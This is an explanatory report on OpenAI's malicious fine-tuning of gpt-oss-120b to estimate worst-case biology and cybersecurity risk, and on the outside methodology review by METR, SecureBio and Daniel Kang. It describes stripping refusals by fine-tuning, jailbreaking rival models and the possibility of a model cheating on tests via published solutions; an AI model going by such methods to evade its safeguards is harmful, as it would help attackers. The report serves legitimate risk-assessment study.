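# The external expert review of OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning analysis for gpt-oss

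## Background: an open-weight release and the risk question it raised

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download, run and retrain. Before the release, it had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It had also asked three outside parties to criticise its method: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the academic Daniel Kang. OpenAI published a list of the reviewers' recommendations alongside the models, showing those it had adopted and three it had declined. How much difference the reviewers made depends partly on what OpenAI was trying to establish and the rules it was following.

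### The models and their release

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are open-weight models. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes, so anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller has 20.9 billion. Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI compressed the weights so that the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. On general tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a model OpenAI had launched in April 2025 and kept on its own servers.

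The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) described the release as a response to competition from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose success had led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to admit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

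OpenAI cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. If someone misuses a model on OpenAI's servers, the company can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Anyone with a copy can also adapt it to a new purpose without repeating the original training, which for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 processors.

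### Why refusals say little about an attacker

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of material, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, one form of fine-tuning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Refusal training uses such methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI taught the models to reason about its safety policies before answering. It had also filtered the pre-training text for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity.

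Developers usually test a model's refusals by sending it forbidden requests and counting the safe responses. On OpenAI's standard set, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to requests about violent wrongdoing. On a harder set of long, realistic conversations, the share of safe responses in the same category was 0.817, compared with 0.845 for o4-mini. When testers combined violent requests with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.983.

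These figures describe the model as OpenAI released it, but an attacker can change the weights. Reinforcement learning can reward compliance as well as refusal. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the experiments, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used it to bring the refusal rate close to zero while keeping the model's abilities. They accept that refusal scores are a useful signal, but see "one key flaw" in relying on them, as the developers of the Gemma and Llama 3 open-weight models had done: the scores apply only to the released version. For example, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't show what the model knows.

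An attacker's prospects depend on how capable the model is. Measuring that requires elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through training, tools, prompting or more computation at run time. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning (MFT), further training that both removes refusals and makes the model as capable as possible in a dangerous domain.

Before any outsider reviewed the gpt-oss work, OpenAI had argued in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, that a test of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. The reviewers could therefore influence how well OpenAI carried out the exercise, but the idea was OpenAI's. The exercise was still unusual. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the model card unique and wrote that developers had historically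 dealt with such problems by ignoring them.

In a model card, a developer describes a model, its tests and its known limits. For its hosted products, OpenAI publishes "system cards", which also cover the protections around the model. It published a model card for gpt-oss because other people would build the surrounding systems and make their own decisions about safety.

### The Preparedness Framework

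OpenAI's own policy for handling risks of "severe harm", the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), governed the release. Severe harm is defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework's three "Tracked Categories" of capability are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open an unprecedented new route.

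In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI counts only help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could have given them. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

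The 2021 baseline makes High a measure of absolute risk, the total harm a model makes possible, because help that several rival models already offer still counts. OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. That question is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already available, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

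To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The tests should approximate what the expected attacker could extract, and the Framework gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do this when OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI's policy is to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, which is somewhat at odds with a paper that offers a worst case. Rather than rely on the scores alone, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

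The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. It may also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, though the Framework does not require it to. The SAG only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints its members, makes the final decision on every release and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. An outside reviewer's comment on gpt-oss could therefore affect the release decision only indirectly, by changing the evidence before the SAG and, through it, the SAG's advice.

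In practice, a finding of High would have made the open-weight release very hard to justify under OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and the Framework describes three kinds against malicious users: making the model robustly unwilling or unable to help, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted people. Publishing the weights rules out the second and third, and fine-tuning could undo the first. Wallace and colleagues write that if small open models reach High, safe releases will probably need new approaches, such as methods that stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. The Framework does allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk and OpenAI says publicly that it is doing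 so.

### Where OpenAI's models stood in the summer of 2025

The first of two other OpenAI models used as reference points is o3, a reasoning model launched alongside o4-mini on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that the SAG had placed both models below High in all three categories. Much of the later argument about gpt-oss relied on this finding, because Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with o3 and found it generally less capable.

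That comparison offers limited reassurance in biology, because o3 was itself only a little below High. METR (2025) describes o3 as close to the threshold. It beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the error in a published laboratory protocol. By July, OpenAI was also describing its earlier models as "on the cusp" of High in biology.

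OpenAI used that phrase when it launched the second model, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. The system combines a model from the o3 family with a web browser and other tools so that it can carry out long tasks online. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that each recent gain in capability might look minor, but several together could push a model past the High threshold. In cybersecurity, it judged the agent comparable to o3 and below High.

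The evidence did not clearly place the agent above or below the High threshold. SecureBio's testers found it roughly level with o3, but better on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions of this kind correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On ProtocolQA it scored higher than the other models in the comparison but below the median expert. Seven specialists each spent several hours with a version stripped of refusals. They found that it could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but also that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. In July 2025 OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the agent, which it could monitor and withdraw, as High.

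Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* lists four safeguards that OpenAI switched on for the agent: training the model to refuse, automated monitoring of biology conversations, human enforcement with the power to suspend accounts, and rapid repair of newly found weaknesses. The safeguards relied on OpenAI's finding that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which would give OpenAI time to notice. The last three depend on OpenAI's control of the model. Only the refusal training carries over to downloaded weights, and fine-tuning can undo it.

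OpenAI soon applied the High label more widely. It treated gpt-5-thinking, part of the GPT-5 family that followed gpt-oss in August 2025, as High in biology, and a year later it was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI made the gpt-oss decision during the short period when its best models were at the biology threshold and it still had to decide whether each new one crossed it.

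### The postponement

Altman announced the open-weight project on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI delayed the release twice. He attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, as quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025).

OpenAI delayed the release a second time for safety testing. On Friday 11 July 2025, with the launch planned for the following week, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* also quotes his explanation that once the weights are out "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led research on the project,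 said "This one can't be deprecated", making the same point.

Altman did not name the tests or the high-risk areas, and did not mention outside reviewers. The public statements do not support linking the delay to the review or to the decision on ChatGPT agent six days later. OpenAI released gpt-oss 25 days after announcing the delay.

### Three documents

Most of what is public about the review comes from three documents. In their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the experiments and results, and say expressly that they do not aim to make a final determination of the risk. That determination is in the model card of 5 August 2025, which reports that the SAG reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning. The model card also lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it declined. METR published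 its own account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release, and OpenAI reviewed and approved it before publication. METR describes what it recommended and how far it thinks OpenAI complied, but it did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

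## How OpenAI estimated the worst case, and what it measured

Wallace and colleagues applied malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b in two separate runs, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and compared the results with those of human experts, o3 and leading open-weight models from other companies. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss would extend what open-weight models could do, how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily someone could use that elicitation after the release.

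OpenAI did no such training for AI self-improvement, the third category in the Preparedness Framework. It judged the model to be far from the High capability threshold, and had already trained it on so many software and research tasks that it expected little gain from a bit more. The tests used a near-final version of the model, while the model card covers the released one, so the paper's scores are not exactly comparable with the model card's.

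### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a harmful field, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can train gpt-oss substantially further but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

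The upper limit makes sense for an estimate of marginal risk, because someone who can build an equivalent model gains little from downloading one. But the limit is imprecise. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which at an assumed price of $2 an hour comes to about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This attacker may therefore differ from a model developer more in expertise than in money.

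The attacker is also skilled, although the Preparedness Framework defines High in biology by what a novice could do with the model's help. Skilled attackers matter to that definition because anyone can copy weights, so one skilled group could tune the model and pass it on to people who could never have tuned it themselves. Wallace and colleagues point out that training the model for general science or ordinary security work, without malicious intent, may raise the same abilities as a by-product.

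In some respects OpenAI was better equipped than the attacker it had in mind. It used the reinforcement learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models, and assembling some of its biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

### The training

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, which produced what it calls a "helpful-only" version. Wallace and colleagues report results for this version separately, so readers can see what an attacker gains by removing refusals and what the later training adds.

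For the biology run, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, because the company's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. The training also used several kinds of biology data. Some came from published question sets and some from OpenAI's own collections, including one made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. OpenAI also built a synthetic set by having o3 plant errors in laboratory protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. In OpenAI's early experiments, this was the skill on which the model fell furthest below human experts. METR connects the addition of this set to one of its own recommendations.

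The cybersecurity run used capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. The training set had 264 high-school-level, college-level and uncategorised exercises in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and web applications. The model worked in a command-line terminal with standard security tools installed. The researchers used Cybench, a separate public set of exercises, to decide when to stop training, and held back the professional-level exercises for the final test.

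A model with web access can cheat on a test by finding published solutions to well-known exercises. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for sites that carried solutions, then blocked all of them and nearly any page that contained an exercise's name or flag. They saw no cheating in the cybersecurity runs.

OpenAI published only an outline of its method and withheld the fine-tuned weights to avoid helping attackers. As a result, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

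### The biology tests

Wallace and colleagues used four internal biology tests. Most of the questions are harmless proxies for steps that would slow an attacker down, such as working out why an experiment failed.

- **Gryphon Free Response** asks long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. A language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The approximate expert baseline is 20%.
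- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is a multiple-choice test on the same five stages. Its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI gives two human baselines. If one takes the experts' most common answer to each question, the score is 80%. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory protocol containing a serious error, reports what went wrong, and asks how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse into open-ended ones, which made them harder. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test, and their median score was 42%.
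- **TroubleshootingBench** tests a similar skill on protocols that are not online. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, then described errors in carrying them out and the failures that followed. OpenAI kept 52 protocols and compared the models with 12 experts on one question from each. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%.

OpenAI labels the second ProtocolQA baseline, 54%, in two ways. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls it the experts' consensus score. These are different quantities, and on the tacit knowledge test they are 17 points apart. The inconsistency doesn't change the result here because every model scored below 42% on ProtocolQA, but it would matter for a model that scored between the 80th-percentile and consensus scores.

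OpenAI lists TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, among the changes it made after the outside review. Its main advantage is that no model can have read the protocols in training. With ProtocolQA, OpenAI could block websites during the test, but it could not remove what a model had already learned from them.

### The biology scores

Wallace and colleagues present their scores as bar charts. The figures in the table are all percentages, and they are approximate because they come from a machine-made transcription of those charts on the website Papernotes. In the table, o3 is a helpful-only version with a browser, and the other companies' models have no browser.

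| Test | Experts | gpt-oss before MFT | gpt-oss after MFT | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 (see above), 42 (median) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
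| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 (80th percentile) | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

These figures fit what Wallace and colleagues write about the results, except on tacit knowledge. They say the tuned model beat o3 by one point on that test, but in the transcription it is about one point behind. In the model card, OpenAI also names o3 as the best model on the test.

The largest gain is on the Gryphon test, and most of it reflects little new skill. Removing the refusals alone took the score from zero to 62.5, and the browser and the biology data added another nine points. On tacit knowledge, removing refusals made almost no difference, browsing raised the score to 75.4, and the biology data added only 0.3. Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and to browsing. An attacker could probably remove the refusals fairly cheaply,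 since earlier researchers had shown that ordinary fine-tuning strips the safeguards from open-weight models.

On ProtocolQA, which tests the skill OpenAI had specifically targeted, the whole procedure raised the score by 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108. The score fell to 22.5 when OpenAI removed the refusals, then rose to 25.6 with browsing and 28.2 with the biology data. These results are consistent with gpt-oss lacking an ability that further training of this kind can't supply, but also with OpenAI's training set being too small or too narrow to bring out an ability the model has.

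Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computation at run time. They had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took its most common answer, a method known as consensus. Consensus did not help on the tacit knowledge test.

How the model compared with experts varied greatly by test. After MFT, it scored more than three times the expert baseline on the Gryphon questions. On tacit knowledge, it beat a strong individual expert both before and after MFT, but it did not beat the experts' consensus. It stayed well below the experts on the two tests of debugging protocols. The case that gpt-oss was below High in biology therefore relies heavily on those two tests, and OpenAI wrote in the model card that the model did not meet its indicative thresholds on "complex protocol debugging tasks".

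### SecureBio's tests

Wallace and colleagues report running four automated tests with SecureBio, which was also one of the three outside reviewers. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a chosen set of pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods. Virology Troubleshooting covers experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts average 22% on its original version, which includes images. Because gpt-oss cannot read images, Wallace and colleagues tested every model on a text-only version with 101 questions. World-class Biology has 70 open questions on specialised topics that few people know well.

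Averaged over the four tests, the tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to the Papernotes transcription of Wallace and colleagues' chart, the fully tuned model scored higher than o3 on pathogens (53.6 against 49.0) and molecular biology (48.8 against 47.5), but lower on World-class Biology (47.9 against 54.8). The transcription has no virology score for o3. On the other three tests, a version with browsing but without the extra biology data did just as well overall as the fully tuned model, which is another sign that the data added little.

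In the model card, OpenAI describes SecureBio's findings differently, saying that the tuned model generally performed above DeepSeek R1-0528 but "remained below our OpenAI o3 models in overall reliability and depth". The two descriptions cover different evidence, because SecureBio's assessment also included long design tasks, tasks the model carried out as an agent, and manual red-teaming, in which people probe a model by hand. A model can match another on short questions and still be less dependable over a long piece of work. OpenAI gives no scores for this wider set, so readers have only its one-sentence summary to support the claim that gpt-oss was behind o3.

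The model card also reports results for a larger, 350-question SecureBio virology test. Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 did best. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the protocol tests, which also concern failed laboratory work. One difference is that the virology questions offer a choice of answers, while on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench the model has to find the fault and write the answer itself.

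### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity training made much less difference. Wallace and colleagues scored the professional exercises by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. MFT raised the score slightly, by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the tuned model three percentage points below o3.

Removing refusals and letting the model browse had both helped in biology, but neither helped here. The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as losing time on slow commands, mishandling tools, and dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised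 that 264 more exercises changed little.

They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, where it had to plan and carry out a whole operation. Four were easy. The fifth, an online shop of medium difficulty, required the model to move between several machines and combine several weaknesses. No model solved any of the five without help. The two documents give different results for the tests in which the researchers supplied hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes. In the model card, OpenAI states that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

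These tests have no measured human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the exercises. In their view, a low score strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but a high score would not prove that it had reached High. A score of zero on the easy networks is good evidence that a model lacks those skills, at least with the tools and prompts OpenAI used.

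The researchers then tried two other ways to improve the score. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points, and by their account neither would have brought the model level with o3. The model card puts the gap at only three points, however, so the order of the two models on this one test is not very reliable. OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity, so the conclusion would have been the same if gpt-oss had scored slightly above it.

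### How many attempts would an attacker need?

Real attackers can also simply try again. To estimate what that would bring, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on the professional exercises:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of failing every time would be (1 − p)^k. In practice, a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason. The exponent α accounts for this by counting k attempts as k^α independent ones. When α is below 1, each new attempt adds less than the one before.

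To find how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate T, written as a fraction, one can rearrange the formula:

k = (ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p))^(1/α)

Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching a target of 75% takes 367 attempts. They do not give their values for p and α, but an invented example shows how strongly α affects the estimate. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, reaching 75% takes the equivalent of ln(0.25) / ln(0.8), or about 6.2, independent attempts. If α were 1, seven real attempts would be enough. An estimate of 367 would require an α of about 0.31, and reaching 90% would then take roughly 1,900 attempts in total.

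Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and there are good reasons for caution. The formula uses a single success rate for exercises of unequal difficulty and assumes that the model would eventually solve all of them. If it can't solve some of them, the real curve will level off, and even 75% might be out of reach. In a chart caption, they also write that it would take hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, which they describe as professional human level. This doesn't match the formula, under which 50% needs exactly half as many independent attempts as 75%, and therefore at most 184 real attempts if α is no greater than 1.

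How much the number of attempts matters depends on the target. An attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private machine could run hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. On a live system, each failure risks discovery, so Wallace and colleagues expect that needing so many attempts would deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

### From the scores to "below High"

The argument about absolute risk rests mainly on a comparison with o3. The SAG had already judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss, even after MFT, did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal tests. If those tests measure the relevant capabilities, gpt-oss should be below High as well.

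The comparison with o3 is weaker in biology than the internal scores alone suggest. On SecureBio's automated tests the two models were about equal, and o3 was close to the threshold. A small error in the judgement of o3, or a modest improvement in elicitation, could therefore matter. The human baselines for protocol debugging also support the argument, and they do not depend on o3. The tuned model scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA against a median expert's 42, and 25.7 on TroubleshootingBench against 36.4. These gaps are sizeable, but their relevance to a novice's chances of creating a biological threat depends on how well such tests represent laboratory work.

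Both supports also depend on how close MFT came to the most an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and had gaps. The cybersecurity set, for instance, had many cryptography exercises but no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. They gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to other agents. They also didn't combine gpt-oss with other models or give it specialised software. For similar reasons, OpenAI says in the model card that its capture-the-flag results are likely "lower bounds on model capability".

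An attacker might also try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of pre-training. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several other biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models performed similarly in biology, as they did on general tests. The researchers concluded that the reduction had not had a substantial effect, and that an attacker might not gain quickly by putting biology text back. Yet they list further pre-training, including on the filtered documents, among the methods that could raise the scores. They did not try it, so the o4-mini comparison is only indirect evidence of how much an attacker would gain from it.

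"Worst case" is best understood as the worst case that OpenAI managed to produce with strong training methods, limited data and fairly basic tools. The conclusion has a comfortable margin for cybersecurity, given the zero scores on the simulated networks. The margin is narrower for biology, and is widest there on the tests where the models had to diagnose faulty protocols in their own words.

### From the scores to "small marginal risk"

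OpenAI assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already download. On average across the four internal biology tests in the table, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 50%, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking about 46%, and Kimi K2 about 44%. On most individual tests, at least one of the other models scored close to gpt-oss. In the model card, OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

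The comparison is uneven, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. They used jailbreaks to get around refusals, but acknowledge that they still underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. This favours OpenAI's conclusion, since gpt-oss would probably have had a smaller lead over fine-tuned rivals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides some outside evidence for this. It reports that removing safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models substantially increased their dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and cybersecurity, especially in larger models. However, those models are older than the ones OpenAI used, and where jailbreaks worked on the rivals, their scores would already include some of that gain.

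TroubleshootingBench is the main exception, and the claim that gpt-oss added little is weakest there. The rivals' lack of tuning does not explain the gap, because gpt-oss scored 23.0 even before MFT and without a browser, while the best rival scored 18.4. Wallace and colleagues report that both the original and the tuned model beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin. With 52 questions, the tuned model's lead of seven points amounts to about four questions. But this is the only protocol test whose material no model could have found online, and it measures the kind of skill that the judgement about High depended on.

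The comparison models also changed during the work. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned model generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI ran its own comparisons with them. On tacit knowledge, for example, the tuned gpt-oss led DeepSeek by seven points but Kimi K2 by only one. OpenAI's finding of little marginal risk became easier to support because other developers had released stronger models.

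Wallace and colleagues admit other weaknesses in the comparison. Some margins of error are several points wide, and the models' ranking changes from test to test. The scores also don't measure practical differences, such as how easily someone can fine-tune or run a model and how often it makes things up. An attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs on a single processor to a stronger one that needs many.

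Wallace and colleagues wrote in the original abstract that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. They also warn that if each developer shows only that its model is little more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could take open-weight models to High or even Critical capability without any single release looking like a large change.

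## Who reviewed the work, what they saw and what limited them

OpenAI did all the fine-tuning itself, so anyone who relies on its estimate has to trust that it tried hard enough and measured the right things. OpenAI says in the model card that it engaged METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to "independently review and validate" the method. The reviewers had different expertise, and two of them already worked closely with the company.

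### The reviewers and their ties to OpenAI

METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without help, mainly in software. By the summer of 2025 it had worked with OpenAI for more than two years. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships on GPT-4 in March 2023 and later on GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI also names METR among the outside laboratories that tested early versions of o3. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although OpenAI and other developers have given it model access and free usage. It still depends on developers' goodwill, because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

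SecureBio had the most expertise in biology of the reviewers and was the most involved in the work under review. It commented on the method, tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss (as it had tested ChatGPT agent), and supplied the virology questions for one of the tests in OpenAI's model card.

SecureBio was therefore reviewing a method that relied partly on its own tests. It knew best what those tests measure, but it was also the reviewer least likely to question their value. OpenAI says that after the review it replaced an outdated virology test with SecureBio's latest version. It doesn't say who recommended this, but using the current version is sensible whoever proposed it. There is no sign that the overlap helped OpenAI's case, since SecureBio's automated tests supported that case less well than OpenAI's own tests did.

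Wallace and colleagues cite three papers that Daniel Kang co-wrote on AI agents that attack software. Two report agents exploiting real vulnerabilities, including "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The third presents CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit weaknesses in real web applications. Wallace and colleagues cite one of the three, on teams of cooperating agents, as an example of a more elaborate system than their own, so OpenAI had a reviewer with direct experience of a stronger technique than those it used. Neither Wallace and colleagues' paper nor the model card mentions any earlier work by Kang for the company.

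### From the early draft to the written advice

The review started with documents, which METR lists as an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a fine-tuned model taking the tests. OpenAI says it also shared unpublished details of the scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) that it used in its Preparedness tests. The reviewers then questioned the paper's authors for one hour, a short time for three parties to ask about two training runs and a large set of tests.

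The reviewers then submitted written recommendations. OpenAI counts 22, and METR says it made 17. METR's advice went to both OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, so the people judging the risk could read it without relying on the researchers' summary. OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss, told METR which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting others. METR later checked these responses against the published paper.

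OpenAI calls the review a "multi-week" process. Neither OpenAI nor METR gives dates, so it is unclear whether the review began before or after Sam Altman postponed the release on 11 July.

The results METR first received came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. OpenAI had tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini first, and that trial produced both the preliminary results in the draft and the transcripts.

One advantage was that the reviewers could still change the gpt-oss experiments OpenAI later published, because it had not yet run them. o4-mini was also a reasonable stand-in for gpt-oss, because the two models performed similarly. A gap in the training data or a badly designed test would probably have affected both.

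But the reviewers could not learn from o4-mini how gpt-oss would respond to the training. They couldn't see, for instance, how little the extra biology data would help on ProtocolQA, or ask why. METR writes that OpenAI "initially" shared the o4-mini material, so more may have followed. However, METR doesn't mention any gpt-oss transcripts, and it bases its judgement of OpenAI's follow-up on the published paper. SecureBio did work with the tuned gpt-oss, but as a tester rather than a reviewer. OpenAI doesn't say whether those tests came before or after SecureBio wrote its recommendations.

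### The scope rules

According to METR, OpenAI also told reviewers that a recommendation was in scope if it would improve the elicitation of dangerous capabilities or add evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for mitigations, which are measures to reduce a model's danger. METR suggested one, which it marked as low priority.

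The deadline was probably the most important limit on the review. Fourteen business days is enough time to add a dataset, rerun a test or rewrite part of a paper. It is not enough to recruit novices and measure how much the model helps them in a laboratory, which would be the most direct evidence about the High threshold in biology. The deadline kept the advice practical for a company about to release a model, but it also ruled out any recommendation that would have taken OpenAI several more months.

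The rules also directed the reviewers to assess the quality of the evidence rather than the decision to release the model. METR calls its scope "intentionally narrow" and did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. METR's view that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its most urgent recommendations therefore does not imply that METR supported or opposed the release of gpt-oss.

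### A review instead of an independent test

METR calls its work a "methodology review", a term from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs. Three months after the release, OpenAI explained why it chose this format in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The document distinguishes methodology review from independent evaluation, in which outsiders test a model using their own methods, and from expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and technical skill for worst-case fine-tuning, and that it was therefore more productive for outsiders to check its claims than to repeat the work.

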